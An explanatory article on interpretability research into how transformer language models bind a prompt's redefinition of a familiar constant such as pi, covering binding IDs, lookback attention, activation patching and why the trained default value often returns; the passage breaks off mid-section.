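# Redefined symbols and constants in transformer activations: how a new value is bound to a familiar name, and why the default often returns

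## What a model must do when a prompt redefines a familiar name

A large language model, a computer program that continues a text, gets most of its information about familiar names from training. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts ordinary text well. The weights come to store that pi is about 3.14159, that doctors are associated with hospitals, and that a NAND gate (an elementary logic circuit) outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, can redefine any of these names. Contracts give everyday words special meanings, and hardware manuals and exam questions redefine an operator for a single problem. The prompt doesn't change the weights. The new meaning exists only in the model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each prompt, so the model must use them to answer correctly while its weights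 still store the old meaning.

Take this prompt:

> Let pi = 4.2. What is the area of a circle of radius 2?

The area of a circle is pi times the square of the radius. If a prompt sets pi to 4.2, a circle of radius 2 has an area of 4.2 × 4 = 16.8, whereas the usual value of 3.14159 gives 12.57. These results differ enough that the answer shows which value the model used.

The *default value* of a name is the value or meaning the model learned for it in training, here 3.14159 for pi. The *stipulated value* is the one the prompt assigns, here 4.2. The *point of definition* is where the prompt assigns it, with the words "pi = 4.2", and the *point of use* is the later place where the calculation needs the number. A *reversion* is an answer based on the default value even though the prompt redefined the name, here 12.57. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) calls this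 anchoring, and *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) calls it semantic override.

### Where a transformer holds the two values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, the short pieces into which a preliminary program cuts the text; "pi" may be a single token, while "4.2" may become "4", "." and "2". Each token position has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describe this vector as a channel that all layers share. Its name is the *residual stream*. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer changes it as follows:

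h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector at each position. If an early layer has added information about 3.14159, adding information about 4.2 does not erase it. A later layer can add a vector that cancels the old contribution, but the architecture does not guarantee that one will.

The two outputs in the sum come from *attention*, which moves information between positions, and the *feed-forward layer*, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. An attention head compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with a vector at each position available to it (the keys). In a model that generates text, only the current and earlier positions are available. The head converts the matches into weights that add up to one, then uses them to combine information from those positions at the current one. Barez and colleagues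 describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLP layers as often transforming features and retrieving factual knowledge.

That division of labour is rough, but it suggests that the model can get the default value of pi from its weights wherever a calculation uses pi, while attention has to carry the stipulated value from one place in the prompt.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are *logits*. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The division is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

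log P(a) − log P(b) = logit(a) − logit(b)

The *margin* is this difference with the stipulated answer as *a* and the default answer as *b*. A positive margin means the stipulated answer is more likely than the default, and a negative one means reversion. When an answer takes several tokens, as 16.8 usually does, researchers can add up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and compare the sums.

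### Four steps from the definition to the answer

To get from "Let pi = 4.2" to 16.8, a model must do four things.

1. **Read the definition.** The activations around "pi = 4.2" have to represent an assignment that holds for what follows, as distinct from a typing error or a false remark about mathematics.
2. **Attach the value to the name.** If the prompt also sets e = 9, the model needs to keep 4.2 with pi and 9 with e. Some research describes the pairing in terms of binding IDs, vectors that mark a name and its value as belonging together.
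3. **Fetch the value at the point of use.** Attention at a later position has to find the definition and bring the 4.2 forward, early enough for the remaining layers to calculate with it.
4. **Let it outscore the default.** The weights still favour 3.14159 and the answers that follow from it, and at the output 16.8 has to finish with a higher score than 12.57.

Real models need not perform these as four separate operations in this order. The list shows where the process can fail, and failures at different places can produce the same 12.57. The model might never have registered the definition, it might not have carried the 4.2 from the start of the prompt to the end, or the default value might have outweighed the 4.2 there.

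Fetching the new value is harder when the name is absent at the point of use. In the worked example, the word "pi" appears in the definition but not in the question about the circle. The question "What is pi times 4?" has the same two candidate answers, but it repeats the word, which gives attention something to match against the definition. To answer the circle question, the model must first arrive at the formula for the area, recognise that it contains pi, and only then look for a local value of pi. A question about the surface area of a sphere requires the same steps, since the formula is 4 × pi × the radius squared.

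Stringli and colleagues tested this kind of difficulty by redefining fifteen constants and asking questions about each at three levels. They set pi, for example, to 4.5, 500 or −10. The easiest question about pi was to give its first digit, the next was to multiply it by 3, and the hardest was "What is the Earth's surface area?" They classed answers after redefinition as correct, anchored (right under the original value) or completely wrong, which included refusals. With the most extreme assignments and free-form answers, Meta's Llama 405B gave no anchored answers at the two easier levels, but gave them for four of the fifteen constants at the hardest.

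The missing name may not explain all of that, since some of the hardest questions do mention their constant, and most also need a longer calculation. In the Earth question, a model has probably memorized the Earth's surface area, about 510 million square kilometres, during training. It could therefore give that figure without using any value of pi, and the answer would still count as anchored.

### Interference and reversion

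A redefined name differs from an ordinary variable in that its new value must compete with one the model learned in training. The prompt "Let x = 4.2. What is x times 4?" also requires a model to read the value, attach it to the name and retrieve it. But x has stood for many different numbers in the training text, so the weights hold no strong value for it that could compete with 4.2. If a model handles x well but makes mistakes with a redefined pi, it can evidently multiply and follow an assignment, and its mistakes have to do with the familiarity of the name.

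The comparison also reveals problems that don't appear in the answers. The following table uses made-up logits and, for simplicity, treats each answer as a single token. Models A and B give the same logits for x but different ones for pi.

| Prompt | Logit of 16.8 | Logit of 12.57 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let x = 4.2. What is x times 4? (A and B) | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Let pi = 4.2. What is pi times 4? (A) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
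| Let pi = 4.2. What is pi times 4? (B) | 10 | 11.5 | −1.5 |

Model A answers correctly. Its margin of 3 makes 16.8 about twenty times as likely as 12.57 (*e* to the power of 3 is roughly 20). With x in place of the familiar name, the margin was 9, which corresponds to a factor of about 8,000. The familiar name therefore reduced the margin by 6 units, and this reduction is called *interference*. Model B lost 10.5 units, which puts its margin below zero and makes 12.57 between four and five times as likely as 16.8, so Model B reverts to the default. Interference is a matter of degree, and a test that counts only right and wrong answers will miss it until the margin changes sign.

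Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapts the Stroop task from psychology, in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The stipulated answer is "forest" and the default is "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" in both the definition and the question, and keeps the same two candidate answers. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, "forest" led "hospital" by a margin of 8.03 with "doctor" and by an average of 16.64 over six bland words. The familiar word roughly halved the lead, but an accuracy score would miss this because the model still preferred "forest" by a factor of about 3,000.

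A margin does not show which of the two answers' logits changed. Suppose a third model starts from the same logits with x, 14 for 16.8 and 5 for 12.57, but gives them 8 and 5 when the name is pi. Its margin is 3, the same as model A's. All of its loss came from a fall in the stipulated answer's logit, whereas most of model A's came from a rise in the default answer's. The two models would need different remedies. Looking at each logit separately helps, but a single logit means less than a difference between two, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

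### How activation patching locates a value

Margins describe the end of the computation. To find where a value is represented or lost before then, researchers use *activation patching*, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces some of its activations with the saved ones. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the replaced activations carry information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model carries that information.

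For pi, the saved run could use "Let pi = 5.1. What is pi times 4?", whose stipulated answer is 20.4. If copying the activations at the digits of the definition into the 4.2 run shifted the output from 16.8 towards 20.4, that would show that those positions carried the value at that layer. Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of pair matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language of the text, and might miss factual recall. Similarly, contrasting pi = 5.1 with pi = 4.2 traces the number, while tracing the familiarity of the name requires a pair that contrasts pi with x.

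The direction of copying also matters. Inserting activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are enough to restore the right behaviour, while inserting activations from a failing run into a working one tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. The two tests can give different results. If the stipulated answer needs both an intact name and an intact value at the point of definition, repairing only one of them in a failing run where both are damaged won't restore the answer. A researcher who tried one position at a time might then wrongly conclude that neither matters, whereas damaging each one separately in a working run would show that both do.

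*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring success by the logit difference, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". This is the same quantity as the margin. One reason is that the logit difference can also detect components that push against the right answer.

### Renaming a symbol and changing a quantity

So far we have treated 16.8 as the right answer and 12.57 as a mistake, but the prompt doesn't fully settle which is right. "Let pi = 4.2" can mean that the letters "pi" now stand for the number 4.2, much as a programmer might give a variable a misleading name. It can also mean that we should suppose the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is 4.2.

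If the prompt only changes which number "pi" names, circles stay the same. A disc of radius 2 centimetres still has an area of about 12.57 square centimetres, but the sentence "the area is pi times the radius squared" becomes false in the new vocabulary. Someone who reads the prompt this way and answers 12.57 has followed the definition and noticed that the question is about a circle. If the prompt instead supposes that the ratio itself is different, the formula still holds and the area becomes 16.8 square centimetres.

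The distinction is familiar from philosophical arguments about convention. Einheuser's *Counterconventional Conditionals* starts from an objection to the view that what exists depends on our conceptual practices. The objection is that this view implies there would have been no mountains in Africa had our conventions been different, which is absurd, because the way people talk has no influence on Africa's geography. Nor does it influence the area of the disc of paper. Such verdicts seem to rest on the principle that we always judge truth by our actual conventions, even when we imagine people who speak differently. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) dispute this principle in *Against Conventional Wisdom*, arguing that some expressions shift the conventions by which we judge. "Let pi = 4.2" looks like a good candidate, but the shift may cover only the word "pi", in which case the area of the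 disc is still 12.57. The answer is 16.8 only if the shift extends to what "the area of a circle" amounts to.

The supposition that pi is 4.2 is impossible, since the ratio for ordinary flat circles could not have been 4.2. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the orthodox view that conditionals with impossible antecedents are all true, or at least not false. On that view, "if pi were 4.2, the area would be 16.8" is no more true than the same sentence with 12.57, so logic does not help choose between them. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, treat suppositions that contradict logic as shifts in what the logical words mean. If suppositions about pi were treated similarly, the two readings would differ only in how many words the prompt gives new meanings.

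Most people who see the prompt in a test will ignore this ambiguity. School exercises routinely say "take pi as 22/7", and pupils understand that they should use that number wherever a formula calls for pi. Read the same way, the prompt calls for the answer 16.8. But the ambiguity affects only some of the questions that researchers ask. For "What is pi times 4?" both readings give 16.8, so an answer of 12.57 ignores the redefinition. The readings give different answers to questions about circles, spheres and planets, which don't mention pi by name. A high rate of default answers to those questions may therefore include some that a careful reader could defend.

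Thota and colleagues gave three commercial models thirty short problems in logic and circuit design. One prompt stipulates that writing two letters side by side, AB, means A + B (the logical OR) and asks for a simplification of AB + A′B, where A′ is the negation of A. The expression is then always 1, whereas under the usual convention it reduces to B. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is hard to defend because the question is only about notation. Another prompt describes a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard truth table. It reverted to the default if the sentence was a definition, but made a sensible correction if the sentence was a claim about NAND gates. Thota and colleagues say the answer fails if the scoring requires the local definition.

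### Four explanations of the default's return

Ambiguity can explain some default answers, but hardly those where both readings agree. The literature offers four explanations for these. First, the stored value may be too strong, so that the new value reaches the output but is outweighed there. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives a similar explanation for errors on its Redefine benchmark, which includes items such as "Redefine π as 462". Second, the new value may not arrive where the model needs it, which leaves the default with no serious competitor. Third, the model may treat a definition as one piece of evidence among others. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) support this view in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, where they found that a single later sentence could reverse a redefinition's effect. Fourth, the cause may be the wording of the prompt and the lack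 of written intermediate steps, without which the model must find the formula, substitute 4.2 and multiply before it produces the first token of the answer.

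## How a new value is attached to a name and looked up again

A model must take in the new value of pi, 4.2, before it can lose that value or give the usual 3.14159 more weight. Researchers call the pairing of a name with its value *binding*. They have studied it mostly with examples involving people, boxes and drinks, where the model can learn the pairings only from the prompt. These experiments show how a model attaches a value to a name that had none before, so applying the results to pi, which already has a value, takes some inference.

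### Binding IDs

Most later work builds on an idea from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. They call Alice and Bob entities, and France and Thailand attributes. To answer "Bangkok", the model must have linked Thailand to Bob.

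Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, the *binding ID*, and includes it in the activations of both the name and the attribute. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the attribute with the same ID as Bob. In the simplest version of the proposal, the ID is a vector that the model adds to whatever else it represents at that token:

Γ_E(name, k) = f_E(name) + b_E(k)

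Γ_A(value, k) = f_A(value) + b_A(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, counting from 0, and Γ_E and Γ_A are the activations at the name and at its attribute. The content term f_E(name) depends only on the name, and the binding vector b_E(k) depends only on which pair the name is in. Any name that replaced Alice in the first pair would therefore have the same binding vector.

The proposal makes two predictions that don't depend on addition. One is *factorizability*, which means that all the information the model uses about an attribute should be stored at that attribute's own token. If a researcher replaces the activations of the first country with those from a prompt where the first country is Italy, the model should answer as if Alice lived in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern while holding the activations of the other names and countries fixed, which kept the swap's effect from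 spreading through the rest of the text. When they replaced both the first name and its country, the model matched the new name to the new country, and when asked about the old name, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

The other prediction is *position independence*. If the model finds Thailand by its ID, it shouldn't matter where in the prompt Thailand appears to be. LLaMA models apply position information in every layer, when attention compares tokens, so a researcher can make an activation appear to come from a different position. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two names, and the answers barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, with whichever country came later gaining some probability regardless of which person the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards recent text and correct for it when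 they compute accuracy.

To test the additive form itself they used the *mean intervention*. Nobody can observe b_A(1) directly, but the difference between two binding vectors is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of second countries over 500 samples, averaged those of first countries, and subtracted:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

The differences between countries average out, which leaves the difference between the IDs. Adding Δ_A(1) to France and subtracting it from Thailand should exchange their IDs without changing what the model represents about either country. The same method applies to the names. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the pairs stated in the original prompt, so an accuracy of zero means the model has completely exchanged the pairs.

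| Question about | No change | IDs of countries exchanged | IDs of names exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second name | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column is the most persuasive because accuracy returned to almost its original level, as it should when each name again shares an ID with its own country. If the added vectors simply damaged the activations, adding more of them would have lowered accuracy further. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

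Binding vectors also carry over fairly well from one kind of prompt to another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from prompts with three people and three countries, then added IDs estimated from the same or other kinds of prompt. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the same kind of prompt, 0.80 with IDs from sentences about who likes which food, 0.71 with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with IDs from short biographies, compared with 0.31 for random vectors. If IDs from "likes eating" sentences largely work in "lives in" sentences, the same mechanism could plausibly bind the new value to the name in "pi = 4.2", although Feng and Steinhardt did not test assignments of numbers.

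Models don't use binding IDs for everything. In one multiple-choice task, the prompt listed options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before a film review, and the model had to classify the review by giving the matching letter. Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. Copying the activations from the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it was almost enough to change which letter the model matched with that option. Under the ID scheme, those activations hold only the option and its pair number, so copying them should have changed nothing. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

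### What the IDs contain

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what these IDs encode and found that it is mostly the order in which items are listed. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations of the box label in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the labels' activations were arranged along one direction in the order their boxes were listed.

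The model uses this direction. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation of "Z" one step along it, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. Further steps led to objects later in the list, though the model sometimes repeated or skipped one. Filler words at the start of the prompt, which shift every later token, barely changed where activations fell along this direction, so it represents rank in the list rather than distance from the start of the text. The direction was also present in prompts where the boxes and objects were unrelated ("the coffee and Box Z are scattered around"), so a model can number the items in a list without binding them to each other.

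This finding is compatible with position independence if the model assigns ranks as it reads. The model would give France the rank "first" when processing it, and France would keep that rank even if a researcher then made its activation appear to come from later in the text.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified 72 attention heads that perform this lookup in Llama-7B, also with seven boxes. The heads fall into four groups. The first group reads the clause in which the box first appears. The second detects the box's position in the list and acts at the box's label in the question. The third carries that position to the last token of the prompt, where the fourth uses it to find the object and copy it into the output. To confirm that the groups pass on a position, Prakash and colleagues patched the second and third groups with activations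 from a prompt about the third of three boxes. The model then gave the third object listed in its original prompt, although the two prompts had no boxes or objects in common.

These 72 heads reached an accuracy of 0.66 when every other attention head was replaced by its average output. The whole model had the same accuracy, and guessing would give 0.14. The same heads recovered between 88% and 97% of the accuracy of three versions of the model given further training. Two of those versions had trained on arithmetic, which raised accuracy on the boxes to 0.82. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from these versions into the original model, the original did as well as the further-trained versions. Training on arithmetic had improved the existing lookup, mostly in its last step.

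### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the lookup almost from end to end in a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The paper describes the model's procedure as a *lookback*. While reading the story, the model stores an address beside a piece of information it may use later. When it reaches the question, it builds a matching pointer at a later token. Attention compares the pointer with the stored addresses and brings the information beside the matching address forward to that token.

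In these stories the model does two lookups. It uses the character and the container to retrieve the rank of the right drink, "first" or "second", and then uses the rank to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues separated the two stages with a patching experiment. In the original story the answer was "coffee", the second drink. They copied in the activation of the last token from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied it at any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story, so the copied activation must have contained a rank. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so it had retrieved the word between layers 52 and 56.

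If a model handled a redefined constant in the same way, its activations would identify the needed value as the first one in the prompt many layers before they contained the digits 4.2. The digits would still arrive in time for the model to state the value of pi, but to multiply pi by 4 in the same forward pass, it would need them while it still had layers left for the calculation. The stories involve no calculation, so they can't show whether a model retrieves numbers earlier when it has to compute with them.

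### Three ways to find a value

The work on ordering suggests that a model finds a value by its place in the list, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that this holds only for short lists. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to twenty items. They ran two models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two of those tasks.

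One experiment tests what kind of information the model uses to look up an answer by copying the last token's activation from a second prompt into a run on the first. The first prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The model's new answer to the first prompt depends on what the copied activation specified.

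| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |

The *lexical* mechanism matches the queried word itself, as most people would probably expect. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word, which is needed because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by matching "Tim" there. The activation at "Tim" can't include tea, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model uses a pointer to Tim that it stored when it read "tea".

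Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive pointer is just the already fetched answer by changing the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first. Copying the activation from just before the fetching step no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, since the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying the activation from one layer later did make the model answer "cod".

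With twenty items, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them. Many of the other answers there came from items close to the right place, as though the model knew roughly where to look. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to single items and made up for this vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the combination in a formula for the score of item i:

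score(i) = positional bump centred on i_P + lexical weight if i = i_L + reflexive weight if i = i_R

The three indices are the items that each mechanism selects, and the bump is a bell curve that is widest for items in the middle of the list. The formula matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for assuming all items are equally likely.

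Word order determines which of the two sharper mechanisms, lexical or reflexive, matters more. When the answer came last in its group, leaving the lexical term out of the formula lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75, while leaving out the reflexive term hardly mattered. When the answer came first, the reflexive term was the important one. "Pi = 4.2" puts the name before the value, and questions usually ask for the value, so where position isn't enough to find it, the model should rely mostly on lexical lookup. However, the lexical mechanism weakened as Gur-Arieh and colleagues put more filler text between the items, up to about 10,000 tokens in all. The positional mechanism took over part of its role but became less precise, especially for the earlier items.

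### Why models develop binding IDs

All these models learned their binding IDs from ordinary text. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out which conditions produce such IDs. In their binding task, the network read two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to answer "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and the pairings changed every time, so memorising pairs would not help.

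Li and Webb's intervention resembles Feng and Steinhardt's but acts on the question. At the queried name, they subtracted the average vector for "belongs to the first pair" and added the one for "belongs to the second pair", or the reverse. When the training data were varied, the network then gave the other pair's attribute in 100% of cases, even for names they had not used to estimate the vectors. The figure fell to 44% when each token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it was 23%. A network without attention also reached 100%, so Li and Webb conclude that varied data matter more than the transformer's design.

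Although pi has played one role throughout training, the 44% doesn't directly apply to it. The fixed roles in this experiment were name and attribute, and pi is still a name when a prompt redefines it. The experiment also didn't pair any name with one attribute more often than with the others. The result suggests that a model exposed to many different pairings will develop general-purpose IDs, but it doesn't show how well those IDs work for a name that training has almost always paired with the same number.

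One definition can also refer to another, as when a prompt sets pi = 4.2 and then k = pi. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) examines such chains in a transformer trained on small programs. It changes the number at the start of a chain and patches activations between the two versions to find which components carry the number to the end. Late in training, the model reliably followed chains of any length, but these variables, too, had no values outside the program.

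### What changes when the name is pi

The additive formula suggests why a familiar name is hard to redefine, though this is an inference that the binding experiments didn't test. At the definition, the activation of pi would be f_E(pi) + b_E(0). The binding vector b_E(0) lets the model reach 4.2, but the content term f_E(pi) is still there and leads to 3.14159 through the facts stored in the weights. The model can find where Alice lives only through the binding vector, because it didn't learn in training where this particular Alice lives.

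The capitals prompts combine both kinds of retrieval. The model uses binding to get from Bob to Thailand, then a stored fact to get from Thailand to Bangkok. In a redefinition, binding and the stored fact instead give different answers for the same step.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested a harder version of those prompts, which is closer to the question about the circle. They stated that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that "the person living in Paris likes tan", then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b answered 73% to 79% of such questions correctly. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 28% when they swapped the IDs of either the names or the countries, and returned to over 70% when they swapped both. So a model can use a bound value in a longer chain of reasoning. But this question still mentioned Elizabeth, unlike the circle question, which never mentions pi.

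When a prompt contains only one definition, a model may not need binding IDs. It could use lexical lookup to find the one place where the prompt says "pi", or, more crudely, use whatever number the prompt has assigned. The control question "Let pi = 4.2. What is e times 4?" can expose the cruder method. The constant e is about 2.718, so the right answer is about 10.87. A model that answers 16.8 has used 4.2 without binding it to pi. A correct answer to "What is pi times 4?" therefore isn't enough to show that the model bound 4.2 to pi.

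### Two constants in one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Let pi = 4.2 and e = 9". Under the ID scheme, pi and 4.2 share ID 0, and e and 9 share ID 1. Each question then has three answers to distinguish.

| Question | Correct value | Other constant's value | Default value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is pi times 4? | 16.8 | 36 | 12.57 |
| What is e times 4? | 36 | 16.8 | 10.87 |

An answer of 36 to the question about pi means that the model used the definitions but gave pi the value defined for the other name. An answer of 12.57 means that it reverted to pi's usual value. Prompts with two definitions are more informative than prompts with one, because a prompt with one definition has no second value to confuse with the first.

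The retrieval mechanisms would produce different mistakes. Positional lookup fails by picking a neighbour, so its mistake for pi would be 36, the other constant's value. This should be rare with two constants, because one is first in the list and the other is last, and position works best at the ends. In a list of twenty redefined constants, those in the middle should sometimes get their neighbours' values.

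Lexical lookup fails when nothing in the question matches the defined name. The question may omit the name, as in the circle question, or the definition may use "pi" where the question uses "π". No neighbour is favoured in that case, and the default is the most likely replacement. Lexical lookup could also match the same symbol used with a different meaning. Physicists write e for the elementary charge, so a question about an electron might retrieve the 9 even though the prompt assigned it to Euler's number.

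Reflexive lookup should matter most when the prompt puts the value before the name, as in "Let 4.2 be the value of pi and 9 the value of e". A reflexive pointer can retrieve only words in the prompt, so it couldn't retrieve 3.14159 here, but it might if the prompt added "instead of the usual 3.14159". If it does, a reminder of the old value, which an author might include for clarity, would give the model a second way to return the default.

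A model could fail only on familiar names even if its lookup had weakened equally for all names. The formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues scores only items in the prompt. For pi, it would need one more candidate, 3.14159, whose score comes from the model's weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a prompt sets pi to 4.2 and e to 9. When the model looks up pi, 4.2 scores 10, 9 scores 5, and the default scores 8, so the model uses 4.2. If filler text takes 3 points off both looked-up values, 4.2 drops to 7 and the default wins. If the prompt used x and y instead of pi and e, there would be no default to compete, and 4.2 would still win by 7 to 2 after the same loss.

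### Experiments on familiar names

The closest thing to a binding intervention on names with strong stored associations uses the days of the week. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the normal order of the days did not apply and gave them a new one, for instance one that starts with Wednesday and Monday. They then asked which day comes one step after a given day. During the run, they replaced that day's activation with that of another day from the same prompt.

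In Gemma-31B the answer followed the replacement every time. If Friday's activation replaced Monday's, the model named the day after Friday in the new order. In a prompt with the ordinary calendar, the same replacement gave Saturday. The correct day under the other calendar came up no more often than chance, about one time in seven. So at least in this model, a redefinition can govern how a very familiar word is used, even when a researcher has swapped that word in for another.

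The patch's effect at different depths gives some evidence about when binding happens. About a fifth of the way through the layers, David and Fomin could put the replacement one token away from the day and still change the answer. By 45% of the way through, it worked only at the day itself. They interpret this as a change from a free-standing identity to one bound into the new order, although they ran this control at just two depths. They also compared activations at different positions in the question. The activations still reflected the ordinary week at the word for the day, and reflected the new order only towards the end of the sentence. One would expect this if the content term survives redefinition and the new information is added to it later.

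In smaller models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the replacement worked only in early layers, and often under only one of the two calendars. Even the clean result from Gemma-31B doesn't test binding IDs, because David and Fomin swapped the identities of the days without changing whatever ties each day to its place in the order. Wang's patches include the new meaning of a redefined word, so they come closer to testing the pairing itself, but they don't isolate a binding vector. Dai and colleagues list the interaction between binding and stored facts as future work, and no published study seems to have run the mean intervention on constants such as pi and e.

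Such a test should use single-token values, such as pi = 5 and e = 9, because interventions on one token don't work well when an attribute is spread over several. A researcher could estimate the binding vectors from prompts about x and y, then use them to swap the IDs of 5 and 9. If the answer to "What is pi times 4?" changed from 20 to 36, the model would be using the same IDs for familiar names. If the model answered 12.57 both times, the researcher could still check the logits of 20 and 36. If those switched order below the default answer, the model would have bound the new value to pi and looked it up, but the stored value would have overridden it.

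## The view that the stored value is too strong

A model could read "pi = 4.2" correctly, bind 4.2 to pi, retrieve it at the point of use, and still answer with the usual value. This could happen if the word "pi" triggers recall of 3.14159 regardless of the prompt. Each number would then add to the logit of its own answer, and the model would give the answer with the larger total. On this view, reversion needs no separate mechanism, because it comes from the same recall that lets the model answer ordinary questions about circles. If so, redefinitions should fail more often when training has tied the name more firmly to its usual value.

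### How a model recalls a stored value

The usual account of recall comes from two studies of facts such as "iPhone was developed by Apple", both summarised in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the activations that matter most for recalling a fact. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they located the information in the middle MLP layers. Geva and colleagues (2023) then described recall as a sequence of steps, which would run as follows for the question "What is pi?".

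1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the name's position with attributes that training associated with the name. The vector at "pi" comes to hold information about circles and about 3.14159.
2. Later attention heads, working at the last position of the prompt, read the enriched vector, select the attribute that the question asks for and write it into the residual stream there.
3. That addition raises the logit of the stored answer.

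Word order favors the default. In "Let pi = 4.2", the name comes before the number, so the vector at that first "pi" can't depend on 4.2. At a second "pi", in the question, the model could take the definition into account and skip the enrichment. Ortu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small suggest that the enrichment still happens. They used prompts that state a false fact and then repeat its opening words, and converted the vectors at the subject (here "iPhone") into logits. The first MLP layer raised the logit of the stored answer from 0.38 to 0.74 at the first mention and from 0.9 to 1.93 at the second, after the prompt had contradicted the fact. Ortu and colleagues note that logits read from such early layers are not very reliable.

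Later work complicates this account. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 small that carry the name of the country to the last position, where the model can treat it as the input to a "capital of" function. The lookup may therefore happen at the end of the prompt as well as at the name. The layer can also vary with the phrasing. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) ran causal tracing on three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the results pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20 of GPT-2 XL. These are single examples, but they give little reason to expect that a researcher could switch off the default value of pi at one layer.

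### When a frequent default wins

Suppose the definition adds F to the logit of the stipulated value and recall adds D to the logit of the default. If nothing else separates the two answers,

margin = F − D

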